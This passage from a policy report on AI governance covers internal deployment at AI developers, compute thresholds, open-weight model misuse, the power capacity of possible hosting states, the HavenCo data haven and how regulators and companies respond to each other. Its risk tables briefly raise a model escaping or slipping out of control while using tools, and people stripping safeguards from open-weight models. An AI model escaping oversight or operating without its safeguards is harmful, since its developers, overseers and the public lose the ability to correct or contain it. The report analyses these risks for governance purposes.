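A developer's own agents are in a sensitive position because they work with its source code, computing clusters and experiments, while a customer's agent usually has access only to that customer's files. The developer can apply filters and monitoring to its staff's agents too, but coverage may be incomplete. In passages that rud.is quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that its offline monitoring did not cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters.

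The model's capabilities may also exceed the world's defences by the most just before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, then an internal model, could find and exploit software flaws on its own, as Epoch AI (2026) recounts. Only the developer knew about this ability until the announcement, so if an employee had misused the model in the weeks before, or the model had escaped, outside defenders would not have known what to prepare for.

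Internal deployment is also where AI can most directly speed up AI research. OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this spending had recently been doubling about every month.

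Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that spending rose sharply in late July. Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the company was using its new model to do research on the next ones before customers could buy it.

All of this is inference, so none of it counts towards the model's training compute, however many agents run. The agents may also launch training runs as experiments, but mostly small ones.

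The agents need little hardware. An organisation with 1,000 researchers that used agents at OpenAI's August rate would run the equivalent of about 1,030 agents around the clock. By Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6, one rack of 72 GB200 chips can run about 290 long agent sessions at 35 tokens per second, so four racks would be enough. If OpenAI's model needed ten times as much hardware, a 10 MW site could still run the agents.

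A small host could run the agents but might not have enough computing power for their experiments. OpenAI names computing power as one limit on its progress, and says it may become more important as agents remove other bottlenecks. The developer would therefore need a large amount of it somewhere to test the agents' ideas.

It is also hard to say how much the agents speed up research. OpenAI found that its researchers wrote code faster and ran more experiments, but these are measures of activity. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. The usual formula for this kind of problem is:

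Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not automated + share automated ÷ speed-up of that share)

If agents sped up half the work on a project by a factor of four, the whole project would go 1.6 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. But the share of work that is automated grew throughout 2026, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

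Restricting one model does not necessarily slow research much. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its own risk policy, and limited Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing used for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while RL computing on other models rose by 17%. The increase offset about 85% of the loss, which implies that total RL computing fell by only about 2%.

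This was one company over one week, and the researchers may have used the chips for less valuable work. But it shows how quickly a developer can redirect computing power when a rule covers only one model. A government would have to limit more than the newest model to slow AI research in general, and it could limit internal use only if it knew about that use.

### Is computing a good measure of danger?

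One reason for a government to control pretraining is to act before a dangerous capability exists. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after release. They do know in advance roughly how many FLOP they will use. More computing has usually produced more capable models, and GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Only a few companies can afford such a run, and Belfield expected each to do one or two a year. A regulator could therefore concentrate on 5–10 companies.

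*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that chips are much easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. Big clusters use so much power that outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, officials can count them, and very few companies make them. Belfield compares the chip supply chain with that of nuclear technology, in which each controlled product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

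Controlling pretraining also addresses every risk at once. If nobody creates a more capable model, nobody can steal it, strip its safeguards, lose control of it or use it to build its successor. Controls on later stages each address only some of these risks, and most stop working once the weights are public.

Pretraining is only the first source of a model's capability. A training-compute threshold that counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining would cover improvements like those OpenAI made to one base model over 18 months. But no such threshold covers the gains from letting a model reason for longer when it is used.

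The amount of computing is also "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), because it is a rough guide to capability, which is itself a rough guide to risk. Two models trained with the same FLOP could pose very different risks if one developer filtered biology out of the training data and guarded the weights, and the other did neither.

The same capability also gets cheaper over time. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers increasingly worry about cheaper, more efficient models as well as frontier ones. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model about five months newer. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, any frontier capability is expected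 to become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

Training gets cheaper as well as inference. "Effective compute" adjusts for this:

Effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency of the methods compared with a base year

Suppose better methods cut the FLOP needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP in the base year would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, well below the thresholds in Europe, California and New York. A government would have to lower its threshold every year to keep covering the same capability, and each reduction would bring more companies under the rules and make more countries suitable as hosts.

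Both sides make concessions. Sastry and colleagues accept that computing alone does not determine capability, and they list more efficient algorithms and small specialised models with dangerous abilities among the limits of their approach. They would also exclude small-scale computing from control. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if scaling failed, algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. By late 2026 scaling had not failed, but developers had made progress on algorithms and distributed training.

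*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges that training compute is relatively easy to measure and useful as an initial filter for closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler also treat compute thresholds as an initial filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), where they consider tests of capability and effective compute as alternatives. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available within a year, but somebody has to build the frontier model first. A worldwide halt to pretraining would not remove existing models, but it would eventually leave developers behind the frontier with less to copy.

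The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a threshold is for. If a run above 10^26 FLOP triggers a safety test, the developer of a harmless model has to do some unnecessary paperwork. If it triggers a ban, that model is prohibited because of its training compute alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. A hard cap is also the rule most likely to send developers to a haven. A government could defend a cap as a crude way to delay development, but not as an accurate measure of which models are dangerous.

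### Have modified open-weight models caused more attacks?

The added harm from a modified open-weight model is the harm people do with it minus the harm they would have done anyway with a closed model, older tools or their own skill. Nobody has measured this difference. AISI found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of recent open-weight models, and it describes the release of models with dangerous capabilities as an irreversible risk. This evidence shows that people could use such models to do harm, but it doesn't show how many have.

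The best direct evidence on whether ordinary people are being attacked more often comes from two polls that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026. By the second poll, Anthropic had released Fable 5 (in June) and Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights (in late July). *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Falkman Olsson and Edelman, 2026) found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is evidence against a sudden, very large wave of attacks on individuals.

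Polls can easily miss smaller changes. If each poll asked 1,000 people and 10% had experienced an incident, the margin of error on the difference between polls would be about 2.6 percentage points. The polls would usually miss a real increase from 10% to 12%, even though it would mean more than five million additional victims. The September poll also came at most about two months after the release of Kimi K3's weights, which may be too soon for criminals to have adapted the model and built it into their operations.

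A poll of individuals also misses attacks on companies, hospitals and governments unless the victims' customers notice. Martin (2026) writes in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* that British organisations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the data regulator between July and September, the most in any quarter. But the regulator put most of them in a catch-all category, so the type of attack in those cases is unknown. Reports of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025, and there were 321 in the first nine months of 2026.

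Other figures also show different trends. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that a US government list of software flaws used by attackers had gained 246 entries by the end of September, one more than in all of 2025. Yet a privacy organisation counted about 10% fewer data breaches in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Victim counts are even less reliable. In one April breach, the attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people, while public filings confirmed about 18,400.

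Cybercrime may have worsened in the autumn. Criminal groups named more than 1,200 new victims in October, nearly two-thirds more than a year earlier, according to the security company Sophos, cited by Martin. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reported on 1 December that some security companies blamed AI for a surge in demand, although others did not see the same problem. Sophos' Rafe Pilling named AI as one of several causes, but said basic security measures could still prevent many of the most successful attacks, which suggests that many attackers do not yet need a frontier model.

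These figures don't record which model an attacker used, so they can't be used to separate the effect of open-weight models from that of closed ones. AI also helps defenders. According to Epoch AI, notable organisations published about 1,550 serious software flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Fixing these flaws in time leaves attackers fewer ways in, but attackers can use the published details to target any that remain unfixed.

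Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models have made it pointless to debate restrictions on closed ones. AISI instead treats the same few months of lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Uren is right that restricting a closed model cannot keep its abilities from attackers permanently, but a delay of several months is still useful if defenders with early access can fix important flaws before open-weight models catch up.

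For biological attacks, the absence of incidents is much weaker evidence. If modified models doubled the yearly chance of a very serious attack from 1% to 2%, any given year would still most likely pass without one. A government could not wait for a trend in such attacks before deciding whether the models were too dangerous.

The table shows the danger each activity adds when the previous steps have already taken place.

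| Activity | What danger it adds | How soon | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a frontier model | new knowledge and abilities, and new weights to steal | theft: during the run; other risks: mostly after post-training and testing begin | the developer, its home government, the host, chip suppliers |
| RL and other large-scale post-training | better hacking and research skills; loss of control while the model uses tools | during the run | the developer, its home government, the host; chip suppliers for the largest runs |
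| Internal deployment | loss of control and faster AI research | from the first day of use, often before release | the developer and its home government; the host, if it knows |
| Selling access to a closed model | misuse by customers who get past the safeguards | from release | the developer, by closing accounts or withdrawing the model |
| Distillation | copies of existing skills without the original safeguards | weeks or months after the teacher becomes available | the teacher's developer, in part |
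| Publishing weights | permanent access for everyone | immediately | the publisher or its government, but only before release |
| Removing an open-weight model's safeguards | easier misuse of abilities the model already has | hours or days after download | almost nobody |
| Running modified models at scale | more attacks at once, especially hacking | as soon as the attacker has chips | data centre operators and the host, if they detect it |
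| Storing weights at more sites | more opportunities for theft | as soon as a copy arrives | the developer and the site's operator |

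## What could hosts of different sizes do, and what would hold them back?

A host's electricity supply sets a rough limit on the work it can take on. To estimate how much power a cluster needs, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to include the other computer equipment, then adds an overhead for cooling. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so at an efficient site with a 10% overhead it needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW). The computing a host can do in a 30-day month is then:

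FLOP per month = (power ÷ 1.4 kW) × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 2.6 million seconds

A host with 1 MW can run about 710 H100s. At 30% utilisation, they perform about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a month.

Current chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI lists about 1.02 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, on 824 MW of IT power, which excludes cooling. Even with the higher 40% overhead that Epoch AI assumes for such sites, each H100-equivalent needs 1.1 kW. Developers can also double a chip's peak speed by calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, as Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now do. With both changes, 1 MW provides up to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP a month, though utilisation may fall because faster chips spend more time waiting for data.

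| | 1 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in a month, H100s with 16-bit numbers | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| FLOP in a month, current chips with 8-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Largest nine-month run on current chips | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| Long agent sessions at once, with Kimi K2.6 | 1,450 | 145,000 | 1.45 million |
| Cost to build | $30 million | $3 billion | $30 billion |

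An independent estimate supports the 16-bit figures. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that is nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP a month from a site somewhat smaller than 1 GW.

In a month, the 1 MW host's H100s could finish more than a thousand fine-tuning jobs of a billion tokens each. They could train a student model on 13 million collected exchanges in under a day, and pretrain a model like Kimi K2 in five and a half months. If the host instead used its power for inference on current chips, it could give 17 million people ten short answers each per day.

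A 100 MW host could repeat Cursor's further training for Composer 2.5 in two months or less. It could match the largest known training run in nine months on H100s, or in less than four months on current chips. A 1 GW host could match that run in under a month on either type of chip, and would have computing capacity for the experiments that precede it.

### Thresholds and the frontier

A fixed compute threshold gets easier to reach every year. According to Epoch AI, chips' performance per dollar is rising by 49% a year. Their cost per watt has barely changed, so performance per watt should be rising about as fast. But to keep up with the largest runs, a host that replaced all its chips every year would still have to increase its power supply 3.4-fold each year.

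The table shows how much power a host needs to finish a run in nine months with the newest chips. The last row assumes that the largest run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2026.

| Training run | Late 2026 | Late 2029, if trends continue |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | 0.8 MW | 0.25 MW |
| California and New York threshold, 10^26 FLOP | 8 MW | 2.5 MW |
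| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 41 MW | 12 MW |
| The largest run at the time | about 400 MW | about 15 GW |

The largest run may never reach the last figure, because 15 GW is about the combined IT power of all 96 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database. Even if growth slowed to twofold a year, a host with a fixed power supply would still fall further short of what the largest run needs.

Forecasts of model numbers show the same split. In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), 235 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030 (61 to 528 across all scenarios), but only 11 of the models published in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. A mid-sized host could therefore exceed a fixed compute cap without coming close to the frontier.

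### Four kinds of host

A microstate or a special economic zone might manage 1 MW of power. In the 1990s, companies in the Caribbean territory of Anguilla called themselves data havens (Grimmelmann, 2012, *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*). A data haven is a place with good computers and permissive laws on their use. But Anguilla prohibited pornography and gambling, and its courts could order a company to close. A special economic zone could get more electricity from the surrounding country, but that country could also change the zone's rules.

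Malaysia is a mid-sized state with spare power. Epoch AI lists DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, as the world's fifth-largest AI data centre by IT power, at 473 MW. If its chips were as efficient as Abilene's, the site could repeat the largest known training run in about five weeks, even using 16-bit numbers. So Malaysia may already have enough hardware at one site to host frontier pretraining. It would still need a developer with the skill to do the run and the right to use the chips for it.

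Money alone does not secure a supply of advanced chips. Even the UAE, a rich state with a gigawatt campus under construction, agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get them. For AI, this weakens the argument in Grimmelmann's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) about Kinakuta, an oil-rich sultanate that becomes a data haven in a Neal Stephenson novel. Grimmelmann argues that oil wealth would let such a country stand up to others, and that if Kinakuta could not make a data haven work, no country could.

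The fourth kind of host only registers the company, while the hardware stays elsewhere. This requires little more than a company register and some lawyers. A developer might pay lower taxes and hide its owners there. Hiding its owners could help it open accounts for distillation or order chips through a subsidiary, until someone traced the parent company. But registering there doesn't exempt the developer from rules based on where the chips are or where it sells the model.

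### HavenCo

The best-known attempt to run a data haven took place on Sealand, a wartime sea fort about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, occupied the fort and declared it an independent principality in 1967. No country recognised it, and in 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters far enough to include it.

In 2000 two entrepreneurs, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, launched HavenCo there to rent out servers beyond the reach of foreign courts. They banned spam, hacking and child pornography but allowed almost everything else. They expected revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. HavenCo itself was first an Anguillan company, then a Cypriot one.

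The business never came close to that. HavenCo had about ten customers, mostly gambling sites, and Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as on land. After its fibre provider went bankrupt, HavenCo was left with a satellite link of 128 kilobits per second, which would take about a year to send Kimi K2.6's weights.

HavenCo also fell out with its host. In 2002 the Bates family refused to let it host a film-streaming business because they feared the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. Lackey agreed to leave and let Sealand run the company under a new arrangement. By Lackey's account, Sealand broke the agreement within days, locked him out and did not pay him what the company owed. Roy's son Michael disputes this and says he too put a lot of time into HavenCo for almost nothing. By 2006 HavenCo was running its service from London, according to The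 Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part II*.

Grimmelmann gives two main reasons for the failure. One is that few people needed the service. A German court could order a company in Berlin to hand over email stored on Sealand and punish its managers if they refused, so the service would not have helped the Berlin construction company that a journalist had imagined using it to hide email from German courts. Criminals could rent a server elsewhere with a stolen credit card, and people who shared pirated films used free software at home.

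The other reason is that Sealand's law, which HavenCo relied on, did not protect it from Sealand's rulers. Grimmelmann concluded in a post for the Social Media Collective (2012) that HavenCo failed "not from too much law, but too little".

Much of this applies to AI. Alder, the imaginary developer that trained in country B and kept its headquarters in A, is like the Berlin company, because A can give orders to its managers. Removing the safeguards of an open-weight model is like sharing pirated films, since people can do it cheaply at home and don't need a haven. Developers would also have to trust the host government, because if it seized a gigawatt campus it would get billions of dollars' worth of chips and perhaps a copy of the weights.

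HavenCo is a weaker comparison for frontier pretraining. Its customers had cheap alternatives, but a developer facing a hard cap at home has no easy way to use 85,000 chips in secret. HavenCo's customers also wanted to do business abroad, whereas Birch, which moved its headquarters to B and used its model only for research, does not need foreign customers. A larger state could also provide reliable power, fast connections and courts that enforce contracts. HavenCo's failure is therefore good evidence against tiny havens and against moving only the computers, but weak evidence that a wealthy state could not attract a developer willing to move completely.

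### Why would a state want the role?

A 100 MW data centre full of H100s could earn about $1.4 billion a year if it rented out every chip at $2.25 per hour, but most of that would go to whoever paid $3 billion to build it. If the owner were foreign, the host would mainly receive taxes, wages and payments for land and electricity. The electricity would cost about $70 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Construction would provide many jobs for a year or two, but running the site would take far fewer people.

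Influence may matter more to a government than money. A host could ask for early access to models, training for its own engineers, or a say in decisions it would otherwise have no part in. Larger countries would also find the host harder to ignore.

Some of this pitch comes from people with an interest in it. In a 2026 article for the FII Institute in Saudi Arabia, Tobey, a lawyer at DLA Piper, compares heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which swells in one place when pressed in another. The comparison explains why a Gulf state might expect to gain from strict rules elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that developers have moved.

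Permissive rules may harm the host's own residents. The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), warns that AI companies experiment on vulnerable populations where regulation is permissive. A country could avoid most of this danger by hosting only training and not letting developers test products on its residents.

The host could also lose its investment. Nearly a third of the cost of a gigawatt site goes on land, buildings and utilities, which are worth much less if the owner removes the chips or cannot replace them. And if a model trained or running there caused serious harm abroad, other governments would probably blame the host for allowing it, even if its officials knew nothing about the work.

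### A game between regulators and companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. First, a government decides whether to regulate. Each company then complies with the rule or evades it. If a company evades it, the government can tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Finally, the company may leave the market.

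Suppose A requires a licence for large training runs, and waiting for one would cost Alder $280 million. Moving the run to B would cost an extra $200 million. Alder also sees a 50% chance that A will later extend the rule to models trained abroad, which would cost it another $300 million. Moving therefore has an expected cost of $350 million, more than the wait would cost, so Alder complies. If A instead bans the run and Alder expects to earn billions from the model, Alder would still gain by moving. A could respond by banning sales of the model, and Alder would have to choose between the model and A's customers.

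In the local game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, a government may choose not to regulate. If it does regulate, companies may comply, some may comply while others evade, or some may leave the market. Lancieri and colleagues also describe four global outcomes. Countries may keep different rules and accept some evasion, or they may agree on common rules. One large market may set the standard for everyone, as when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Or countries may insist on rules so different that companies have to build separate products.

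Companies also try to influence regulators. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of EU privacy law. A small host that relied on one data centre for much of its tax revenue would be even easier to influence, because the owner could threaten to expand elsewhere.

Lancieri and colleagues' main example of a country that might attract developers with light rules is the United States. They thought President Trump's decision in January 2025 to rescind several safety and transparency measures might encourage developers to move operations there. If Europe capped training and the United States did not, the haven would be the country that already has most of the chips, and American developers could stay where they were.

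In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects that governments will have to trade off evasion against fragmentation, and suggests that countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules. A club could do much more to enforce a training cap if it included the countries that make advanced chips than if it included only countries with many customers.

The model helps show who can respond to whom, but it does not estimate how many developers would move. It also treats leaving the market as the company's last move, whereas Birch's first move is to leave, after which A has few legal options.

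### What outsiders can withhold

Other countries and companies could still put pressure on B or on a developer working there. The table rates how strongly each kind of pressure would affect the main activities. Very large reinforcement learning runs would be about as vulnerable as pretraining, because they also need many chips and skilled staff.

| Pressure | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Inference |
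|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips | strong, and stronger each year | weak | moderate, mainly limits growth |
| Withholding repairs and software | moderate, but slow | weak | moderate, but slow |
| Cutting off finance | strong | very weak | strong for paid services |
| Restricting staff | strong | weak | weak |
| Closing markets | strong only if the developer wants to sell the model | strong only if the developer wants to sell the model | strong for sales abroad, none for internal use |
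| Diplomatic pressure | strong against dependent hosts | weak | moderate |

Under a chip export ban, a host could keep running and fine-tuning models for years on the chips it already has, but without new ones it would soon be unable to match the largest training runs. A 1 MW site needs only about 360 GB200 chips, few enough that a host could get them from the second-hand market or from smugglers.

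Withholding repairs works slowly. If 5% of the chips broke for good each year and the host could not replace them, 86% would still work after three years. Installed software would also keep running without updates. But if an American cloud company operated the site, the US government could order the company to lock a customer out immediately, whatever the customer was doing.

Finance limits pretraining mainly at the construction stage, because few hosts could raise $30 billion without foreign investors or lenders. A $1,000 fine-tuning job doesn't need a loan. Banks can also block a service's income. HavenCo's gambling customers needed to take payments in the countries where they did business, so they set up companies there and usually rented servers there too. Lackey later said that sovereignty was worth little without support from banks.

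Few people know how to run a frontier training programme, so restrictions on staff could severely hamper one. After Lackey left HavenCo, Sealand had almost nobody who understood the technology. Country A could also make it a crime for its citizens to do forbidden work abroad, but it would have to write the law to cover conduct there. In 1968, an English court considered firearms charges against Michael Bates and his father after Michael fired a pistol across the bow of a passing ship. The judge held that Parliament could punish British subjects for firearms offences anywhere in the world but had not done so in the law at issue.

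Closing a market would hurt Alder but not Birch. A government could also block traffic from a haven's servers, which is easiest if the haven has only a few internet connections. Blocking traffic would reduce foreign sales of inference, but a training run could continue with data delivered on hard drives.

Other governments can only apply diplomatic pressure if they know what the host is doing. Epoch AI finds data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. Its database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, and sites below 100 MW are especially easy to miss. A gigawatt campus would be almost impossible to hide, but a 1 MW site could look like an ordinary office or warehouse.

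*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many large systems remotely, so knowing where the chips are is not enough to identify who is using them. Officials from A could demand that B stop a large training run on a known campus, and offer B aid or threaten its chip supply to get its agreement. They would find it much harder to stop someone fine-tuning an open-weight model on a few servers, because B's own government might not know about the servers.
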